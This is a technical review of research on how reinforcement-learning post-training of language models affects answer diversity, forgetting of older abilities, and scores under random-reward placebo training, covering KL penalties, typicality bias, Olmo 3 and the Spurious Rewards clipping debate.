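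An exact right-or-wrong reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so the ideal policy's pass@k can't be lower than the reference policy's on any training problem. If pass@k falls on those problems, the trained policy must differ from the ideal one, and neither the reward nor the objective explains the fall.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues seems to show such a departure. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across several KL coefficients and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favored.

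The researchers present this as a failure of the objective, but the formula predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s should not change. Runs that settled on 2 went against this prediction, and runs that settled on 1 went further than it, unless the base model hardly ever produced a 2. Chance is a likely explanation, because training reinforces whichever correct answer the policy happens to sample more often, and the reward does not correct the imbalance. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the training signal depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on how the policy divides its probability among correct answers. At least some of the narrowing in this task therefore probably came from the optimizer.

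To correct the imbalance, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of each good but uncommon answer just enough to make all the good answers equally likely under the ideal policy. Many runs with this change produced 1s and 2s about equally often.

The change did less for open-ended questions. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on chat prompts with a learned reward model, semantic diversity (how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning) fell from 0.220 to 0.192 under RLOO. It was 0.186 and 0.193 under two versions of the corrected reward. The number of distinct answers per prompt was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after RLOO, and 4.14 and 4.62 with the corrected rewards, with standard errors of about 0.25. The original loss was small, and changing the target didn't restore semantic diversity.

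### Annotators' taste for typical text

The objective can only amplify differences that the reward contains. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human preferences systematically favor text that is familiar and easy to process, which they call typicality bias.

The test used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness rating. An answer's typicality was its average log-probability per token under a large base model. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the two than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

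Even when answers are matched on correctness, typical answers may be clearer or better organized, which would be a good reason to rate them as more helpful. In a broader check that did not match answers on correctness, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of those datasets.

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus α × log(reference probability), where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the ideal-policy formula gives

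ideal policy ∝ reference^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Training preserves the odds between two equally good answers when α = 0, but a positive α shifts them towards the more typical answer, and the shift is larger when β is small. A reward model that learned the ratings perfectly would have the same bias. The bias therefore counts towards the reward model's part of the cost only if the gold reward represents true quality.

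The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The researchers estimated α as 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. For two equally good one-token answers with reference probabilities of 60% and 40%, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 would raise the typical answer's share from 60% to 94%. But the estimates are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so α has to be divided by the answer's length. For 100-token answers with the same probabilities, the typical answer's share would rise only to 61%. The bias could still matter for long answers, because their probabilities often differ by far more than 60 to 40.

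Much of the variety also seems to survive training. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an average diversity score of 30.0 when models were asked for one joke at a time, 58.8 when they were asked for five at once, and 62.5 when they were asked for five with the probability of each. In creative writing, it reports that asking for probabilities recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The models could still write different jokes, though repeating the ordinary prompt rarely produced them. A falling pass@k can likewise reflect a change in what a model tends to try more than a loss of ability.

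### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The formula covers only the training stage that uses a reward, but much of the diversity loss can happen earlier. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity after each training stage in 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. They compared 13 saved models on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt.

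The models came from three lines of training:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct started from Think's SFT model, then had its own SFT on more varied sources, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the share of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

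| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

SFT accounts for the whole net loss of diversity in Think and for 38 of the 66 points lost in Instruct. Capability losses are usually measured from the SFT model. From that baseline, preference training and reinforcement learning caused no net loss in Think but removed 45% of the diversity that Instruct still had. Neither line used a separately trained reward model, since DPO doesn't need one and the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards. Large losses of diversity can therefore occur without such a model.

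The effect of SFT depended on the data. Instruct's SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the original level. DPO then removed more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Instruct had more left. But the two lines also used different preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

Diversity fell even with an exact reward. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning stage cost Instruct diversity equal to 37% of the base model's, the largest loss in any stage other than SFT. The RL-Zero models kept much more diversity overall, but they solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

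Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement among correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, and on the coding benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval it was 38% and less than 10%. A study that counted all lost variety as lost capability would greatly overstate the loss in coding.

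The narrowing had mixed effects on problem-solving. On GSM8K, every model had a pass@16 of 94% to 97%, so the narrowing did no visible harm there. On HumanEval, Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

Diversity also helps when a user takes the most common of several answers. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. Switching off the reasoning didn't restore Think's diversity, which suggests that the narrowing is in the model's weights and not in the format of its answers.

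*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by a different Liu, which found instead that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The conflict makes sense if SFT copies the variety of its training examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by measuring how often two answers to the same prompt matched. On survey questions, three of their four chat models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did. After SFT on enough human responses, all four were close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than the human solutions and others with less, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

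Narrow examples are thus a plausible cause of Think's early loss, but Karouzos and colleagues haven't shown this because they didn't vary the number of source models while keeping everything else the same.

### Training towards one side of a question

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, gave different training methods the same one-sided goal. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six such values, they trained one copy of each model towards each side, making 12 runs per model and method. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model on Llama-3.1.

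All three methods made the models favor the trained side more and more. Under SFT, the models chose it on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The training was meant to produce this preference, so it isn't a loss of capability by itself.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt told them to, which is a loss of capability. This loss extended to topics absent from the training data and, later in training, to answers the models wrote in their own words. With DPO and reinforcement learning, the capability loss after a given number of steps was greater when the penalty for diverging from the base model was weaker.

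In most failures, the models could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the new default, so a model can have a strong default without losing the alternatives.

SFT produced both effects, so neither requires a reward model or a preference objective. The loss doesn't require sampling noise either, because it still occurred in reinforcement learning runs that computed the average reward and the KL penalty exactly over the available answers. However, the training signals were deliberately one-sided, while ordinary preference data mix many goals. The experiments therefore show what can cause the loss, but not how much each cause contributes in a typical chat model.

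### Separating the explanations

The share of the diversity loss that occurs before preference training is easy to measure by testing the base and SFT models with the same prompts and sampling settings. For Olmo 3, that share was more than half in both Think and Instruct. It may not be that high for other models, since broader SFT data can preserve or even restore diversity.

Dividing the remaining loss between the objective, the preferences and the optimizer takes a more controlled experiment. Experimenters could use prompts with a few short answers of known quality, so that they can calculate each answer's probability exactly. They would train several copies of one SFT model on the known quality scores, and several more on a reward model learned from human comparisons, with the same optimizer and β. For any two answers, the formulas above predict

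log-odds after = (1 + α/β) × log-odds before + quality gap / β

Each explanation predicts a different result:

- If the objective is responsible, better answers will crowd out slightly worse ones even with the known scores, while equally good answers will keep their original odds.
- If typicality bias is responsible, the common answer will gain on an equally good rare one, but only in the copies trained on human comparisons. Halving β should double the extra exponent, α/β.
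- If the optimizer is responsible, equally good answers will drift apart even with the known scores, and different answers may win in different runs.

Training has to continue until the odds stop changing, because the formula describes only the end point. The same runs should include some problems that only an uncommon method can solve, so that pass@k can show whether the model solves fewer problems because of the lost variety.

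## Forgetting when the reward is exact

When a program checks whether each answer is right, there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. If the policy still gets worse at something else, the cause must be the task, the optimizer, or the drift the optimizer allows. Training on an exact reward can therefore serve as a control for training on a learned one. It is a rough control, because a reward for correct mathematics may also improve skills used in other benchmarks, which could hide some forgetting.

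### Three tasks and six tests of older abilities

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calling software tools. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. For comparison, they ran SFT on the same prompts. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, WinoGrande and HumanEval.

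Scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed as GRPO raised accuracy on the new task. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and drew their curves from those within two points of the best trade-offs. The result therefore shows that a well-tuned GRPO run can have almost no capability cost, but it doesn't show that this is typical of GRPO runs.

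Answer format doesn't seem to explain all of the losses under SFT. The researchers also compared each model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the GRPO model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what forgetting depends on, using a problem small enough to run hundreds of times. They trained a small network to recognize clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

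Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence on the digits, whatever the training method. KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL accounted for 71%.

This KL runs in the opposite direction from the usual training penalty. It averages over the starting model's answers, so it grows quickly when the new policy stops giving answers the starting model gave. For the policy that dropped 99 of its 100 answers, this KL is infinite, while the usual KL was only 4.6. In the digit problem, the choice of direction mattered little, since the usual direction accounted for 93%.

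The digit problem also shows how two sets of correct training data can cause different amounts of drift. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives each even digit 18% of the time and each odd digit 2%. One training set labels every even picture "0", and another uses the five even digits equally often. KL(trained ‖ starting) for this picture would be 1.71 if the network learned the first set perfectly and 0.11 if it learned the second perfectly.

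The second set is an example of oracle data, meaning the fully correct labels that stay closest to the starting network. SFT on oracle data caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused roughly as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself. In this setting, the amount of forgetting therefore depended on which outputs the network learned, not on the training method. Both tests used only the digit problem.

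They also prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting one, which is the starting policy with its wrong answers removed. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, and the runs that settled on one of two equally good numbers show that real training can end at a different policy.

### Separating fresh answers from wrong answers

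GRPO differs from SFT in at least two ways. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it pushes down the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry task, using four objectives:

| | Model's own current answers | Stored answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |
| Correct and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

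The two methods that trained on the model's own answers preserved its older abilities much better than the two that trained on stored answers. Also learning from wrong answers made little difference.

The result for SimPO, the DPO variant, bears directly on preference training. The policy forgot even though there was no learned reward model and every training pair preferred a correct answer to a wrong one.

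### A second study with a weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT trained the models on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. REINFORCE, unlike GRPO, does not compare answers within a group. The capability cost below is the average drop on the tasks the model did not train on, which include MATH and two safety tests. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative cost means an improvement.

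| Model and training | IFEval gain | Cost | MMLU gain | Cost | Countdown gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
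| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO changed capability by at most half a point in five of its six runs. In the sixth, Llama on IFEval, capability fell by 3.4 points with GRPO, compared with 7.7 with REINFORCE. Both runs used the same reward, and it was exact, so the difference comes from the optimizer.

Some of the losses under SFT look like a change in how the model answers. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. A drop to zero suggests that the model was answering every question as if it were a number puzzle. After GRPO on the same puzzles, the win rate was 42.0%.

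Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL predicts forgetting, using their two smallest models. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. GRPO always had the smallest KL and the least forgetting, which agrees with *RL's Razor*. But of the two kinds of SFT, one on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers and one on the starting model's own, the one with the larger KL often caused less forgetting. After training on MMLU, the smaller Llama lost an average of 34.6 points on the other tasks at a KL of 39.3, but only 28.9 at a KL of 48.4.

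KL is an even poorer guide to forgetting when the comparison is between tasks. GRPO on Countdown gave the smaller Llama a KL of 70.6 with no loss of capability, while one SFT run on MMLU gave the smaller Qwen a KL of 3.0 and a 14-point loss. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports another exception, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its older abilities than an SFT model despite a larger KL.

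Forgetting also depends on the starting policy. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, once with GRPO and once with a variant that gives more weight to low-scoring answers. Both versions solved 73% of MATH500. After the same fine-tuning on code, the GRPO version solved 42.3% and the other 64.5%. In their safety experiments, scores fell as KL grew, but larger models lost less.

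KL on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting for runs that share a starting model and a task, but it doesn't convert into a fixed number of lost benchmark points.

### Why a model's own answers might help

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting to how far each method moves the model from where it started. A model trained on its own sampled answers only strengthens things it already does, so it tends to find a nearby solution. SFT pulls the model towards the training examples, however far they are from what it already does.

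Chen and colleagues explain it by the shape of the policy, using a simulation in which one bell curve stands for the old ability and another for the new task. If the policy is itself a single bell curve, it has to leave the old ability to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than SFT (a loss of 0.70 in overlap with the old curve, against 0.64). If the policy already has two humps, reinforcement learning can move one to the new task and leave the other nearly unchanged, while SFT also moves probability out of the old hump, for a loss of 0.12. The second case probably describes language models better, since they can do many different things. When the researchers put the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to forget too.

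*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) similarly proves that when the old and new abilities are well separated, reinforcement learning disturbs the old one only by an exponentially small amount. But the proof assumes that the training target explicitly includes the old behavior, which a reward for the new task alone doesn't guarantee.

One SFT variant in *Retaining by Doing*, which used the starting model's own correct answers, is hard to explain with the closeness account. According to *RL's Razor*, keeping only a policy's correct answers gives the closest fully correct policy, so these answers should be almost ideal training data. Yet training this variant on MMLU caused the 34.6-point loss on other tasks. The KL of 39.3 shows that training ended far from the policy the data were meant to teach, probably because two passes over at most five stored answers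 per prompt taught the model those particular answers. If so, the forgetting came from the optimizer rather than the training target.

Regenerating the answers at the start of each pass let SFT match or beat ordinary SFT on the target task, with little or no forgetting. Similarly, Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO did as well with answers from a model refreshed every 100 updates as with completely fresh ones.

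But fresh answers may not be the whole explanation. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small models to imitate the word-by-word probabilities of larger ones. They varied the source of the training answers, the direction of the KL in the loss, and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the answers made much less difference.

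These comparisons involved no reward, so their results may not carry over to GRPO. They do show that a single optimizer setting can cause a loss of more than 10 points. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the results of *RL's Razor*, which tried a similar range of rates for both methods. The choice of teacher can also matter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

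### Where the KL penalty applies

Evidence is mixed on whether a KL penalty reduces forgetting, as it should if drift causes forgetting. The language models in *RL's Razor* forgot little without one. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with KL coefficients of 0.05 and 0 and found about the same balance of gains and losses, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. But on OpenLLaMA, larger coefficients prevented some forgetting.

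Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the KL penalty is usually applied to the wrong prompts. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks, one after another, including navigation and financial charts. GRPO forgot earlier tasks even though its reward was exact. A KL penalty on the current task slowed learning without reducing the forgetting.

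They prove a limit that uses the old task's prompts instead. For a score between 0 and 1,

change in old-task score ≤ √(KL on the old task / 2)

where the KL is for whole answers and averages over the old policy's answers. A KL of 0.02 guarantees a loss of no more than 10 points. At a KL of 2 the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. KL on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

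### Keeping mathematics during chat training

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests penalties on three Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics, then on chat with GRPO and a learned reward model. Each penalty applies only to stored mathematics prompts during the chat stage.

Their own method, CoKL, comes from splitting the KL into three parts. If the old model answers correctly with probability Z, then

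KL = KL of the right/wrong split + Z × KL among right answers + (1 − Z) × KL among wrong answers

An ordinary penalty discourages all three kinds of change, including a rise in accuracy, while CoKL penalizes only changes in the mix of right answers. The table shows the average score on three mathematics tests. "Forward" penalties average over the old model's answers, and "reverse" penalties use the usual direction.

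| Model | Before chat training | No penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Forward KL, right answers only | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.9 | 4.1 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 36.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.6 | 35.0 | 41.2 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.8 | 56.0 | 23.6 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 62.2 |

Without a penalty, chat training lowered scores by 41.8, 23.5 and 13.8 points, with the largest drop in the smallest model. CoKL reduced these drops to 9.5, 6.0 and 7.5 points. The three forward penalties are within about a point of one another on mathematics. CoKL's advantage over them is mainly in chat, where the smallest model's reward was 74.4 with CoKL, 67.6 with ordinary forward KL and 74.0 with no penalty.

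Most of the protection therefore seems to come from training on the old model's stored answers, much as mixing in pretraining data protected InstructGPT. Restricting the penalty to correct answers adds little for mathematics.

The 4-billion-parameter model did 32 points worse with the reverse penalty than with no penalty. Penalizing a model for moving away from its old policy on mathematics prompts should not cause such a drop, so the run may have been unstable. The researchers chose the penalty's coefficient using the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and it may not have suited the larger one.

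They also prove that an ordinary penalty limits accuracy. If the old model is right half the time and β is 1, the ideal policy under a forward penalty is right only 71% of the time, while CoKL allows 100%. But the theorem applies when the reward and the penalty act on the same prompts, and in the chat experiment they acted on different prompts, so the scores above don't test it.

The reward model was the same in every column, so the choice of penalty alone changed the smallest model's capability loss by 32 points. The remaining loss may still come partly from the reward. In a sample of chat answers, longer answers tended to receive lower rewards (a correlation of −0.34), which may have discouraged the models from writing out their working.

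### Why the two kinds of cost don't subtract

The near-zero drops in capability show that a model can be trained on rewards for its sampled answers without damaging its other abilities. If a model loses 10 points after GRPO with a learned reward, reinforcement learning alone is therefore a poor explanation. Something about that run must differ from the harmless ones, and the reward model is an obvious candidate.

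If capability drops by 10 points after training on chat but not at all after training on chemistry questions, the reward model did not necessarily cause the whole drop. The prompts also differ, and chat training changes the length and style of answers in ways that chemistry training may not.

A right-or-wrong reward gives GRPO nothing more to reinforce once every answer in a group is correct, but a learned reward almost always scores some answers above others, so the policy keeps changing. Even a flawless reward for chat might have this effect, in which case the extra drift would come from the task rather than from the reward model's mistakes.

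The starting models also differ. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both started from chat models that had already been through post-training. These experiments can't measure any ability lost at that stage, because it is already missing from the baseline. A fair subtraction needs two runs with the same starting model, prompts and drift, and a trusted score for the chat answers.

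## Training on random rewards

An experimenter can keep a run's starting model, prompts and optimizer and replace only its rewards, giving each answer a 0 or a 1 by coin toss. The policy still generates answers and the optimizer still updates it on their scores, but the scores carry no information about the answers. If a benchmark score changes, that change can't come from what the reward favors. By contrast, an exact reward steers the policy towards correct answers, and a length-only reward steers it towards a certain length.

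Training on random rewards can move scores by more than 20 points, although in theory it should not change them. Every answer has the same expected reward, so with any KL penalty the ideal policy is the reference policy.

### Gains from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. They compared a correct reward with four that were weaker or meaningless. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, which solved 49.4% of MATH500 before this training.

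| Reward | An answer earns 1 point if | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its final answer is right | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | it puts a final answer in a box | 13.8 points |

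Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The probability of a reward made little difference unless it was 0. At 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points. At 0, every answer received the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to update on and the model's score did not change.

By contrast, random and incorrect rewards left the Llama and OLMo models' scores about the same or lowered them. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

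Shao and colleagues trace much of Qwen's gain to its existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its MATH500 answers contained code, although it could not run the code and had to write the supposed output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right and 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. Even without training, making Qwen begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

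### Memorized questions and low starting scores

One objection is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the questions and gave the right answer to 2%. This contrast is hard to explain unless many MATH500 questions were in Qwen's training data.

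They then trained the same Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it can't have memorized. Correct rewards improved its results steadily, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on competition problems. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains from meaningless rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' release. (Ten points on AIME is about three problems.)

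The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH500 with the official chat format than without it, and that most of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without that format. Shao and colleagues report that putting a paragraph of Latin placeholder text before each question raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what the untrained model can do with ordinary prompting before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

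These objections weaken the claim that random rewards teach mathematics, but not the case for a placebo, because a run with correct rewards would benefit from the same memorized answers and adjustment to the format.

### How clipping could favor likely answers

Shao and colleagues propose that random updates push a model in a particular direction because of clipping, the rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a probability.

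In their experiments, GRPO made several updates on each batch of answers. Once a token's probability had moved more than 20% from its value before those updates, further updates had an effect only if they moved it back toward that value. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so the pushes cancel on average within the 20% range, but outside it the net effect is to move the probability back.

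A token with a probability of 2% has limits of 1.6% and 2.4%, and clipping pushes it back from either side. A token with a probability of 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. No probability can exceed 100%, so this token never reaches its upper limit. Clipping may push it back up after a large fall, but never pushes it down. Over many updates, the policy should therefore produce its likely tokens even more often.

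Strengthening a model's common habits would help only if those habits tend to produce correct answers. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right in 21% of the answers with code and 40% of those without, so strengthening its habit of writing code would not raise its score.

When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer raised Qwen's score on average, though individual runs varied widely and some reached high scores. Two of the three methods they used to avoid clipping also reduced the number of updates to one-eighth, so those policies had less opportunity to change.

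Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to test optimizers with random rewards. The score stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two methods designed to follow the true gradient. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. On a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while basic REINFORCE did not. The toy result supports the idea of a bias towards likely answers, but the difference between seeds shows that a single run with random rewards can mislead.

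### The reply on clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree that clipping causes the gains. (The Chen of *Retaining by Doing* is a different person.) They repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment several times with the same main settings. Training with clipping could lower the MATH500 score, while training without it often raised the score, which is roughly the opposite of the earlier result.

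They argue on theoretical grounds that clipping happens too rarely to matter. It affected about 0.1% of tokens in the Qwen runs. From this they calculate that the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

I don't think that calculation is conclusive, because it compares the sizes of the pushes and ignores their direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary pushes mostly cancel. After n steps, random pushes of size 17 typically add up to about 17√n, while pushes of size 1 that always point the same way add up to n. The two totals are equal after 289 steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. Clipping's effect is surely less regular than this, but a small correction could still matter over a whole run.

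Chen and colleagues' experiments are a stronger objection. They found that the policy's entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, so both sides agree that clipping concentrates the policy on fewer answers. But scores sometimes improved while entropy was rising, so concentration can't be the only way scores improve. On harder training problems, concentration could also make the policy settle on wrong answers. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, nevertheless presents clipping as the explanation, while the first version presented it as a hypothesis. Because results vary so much between runs, the two sets of experiments may disagree partly by chance.

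### Which models gain

Chen and colleagues offer another account, in which random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose that n of 16 sampled answers are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an exact reward would give the correct answers a total upward push of n(16 − n)/16. The "damage" is the part of this push that random rewards fail to deliver. They prove that

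average damage = n(16 − n)/16

variance of damage = n(16 − n)/64

The average falls from 4 with 8 correct answers to 1.75 with 14, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.44. This fits their observation that scores fluctuate less during training when the model is more accurate.

However, the average damage equals the push from an exact reward, so correct answers receive no net push on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The formula can explain why a strong model's score is steadier, but not why it rises.

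They also argue that memorized benchmarks don't explain the gains, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a stronger model's answers. It improved on MATH500 under random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the questions, did not improve as much. But they also report that both the Llama base model and the stronger model showed signs of having seen MATH500. The comparison therefore can't show that a gain is possible without memorization, though memorization alone may not be enough to produce one.

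Newly generated problems provide a better test. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic word problems. One copy came from the end of pre-training and the other from slightly later, after the first 5 billion tokens of a stage with more task-focused data. With random rewards, the earlier copy gained 4.3 points on average and the later one 26.8. Memorized test questions can't explain the later copy's gain, but its extra training data may have taught it how to handle problems of this kind.

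They then trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination. On answers generated by the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points and the later one gained 4.5. On answers generated by the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. How a model responds to random rewards therefore depends on its weights as well as on the quality of the answers it samples.

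The prompts also affect the results. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. No run scored above 23% once they removed the instruction as well. A placebo run thus includes any effect of practicing on a certain kind of prompt, as well as the optimizer's quirks.

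In general, random rewards help where a model is already well suited to the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) draws this conclusion from several models and tasks, including some with no sign of contamination. Its results with random rewards include a gain of 8.8 points and a loss of 6.5.

### From gains in mathematics to capability costs

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH500 when trained with correct rewards, but only 7.7 of those points depended on which answers earned the reward. Without a random-reward placebo, researchers would have credited the correct reward with the whole gain. For the OLMo checkpoint from the end of pre-training, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random ones 4.3, so almost the whole gain depended on correctness. A placebo result from one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

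The effect of random rewards on a model can't be assumed to hold for the same model at a different point in its training. Across twelve OLMo checkpoints saved during the later stage, the average change under random rewards ranged from a gain of 26.8 points to a loss of 11.8. The loss is the most relevant result here because it occurred without a reward model, yet a team that saw the same drop after training against a learned reward model would probably blame the reward model.

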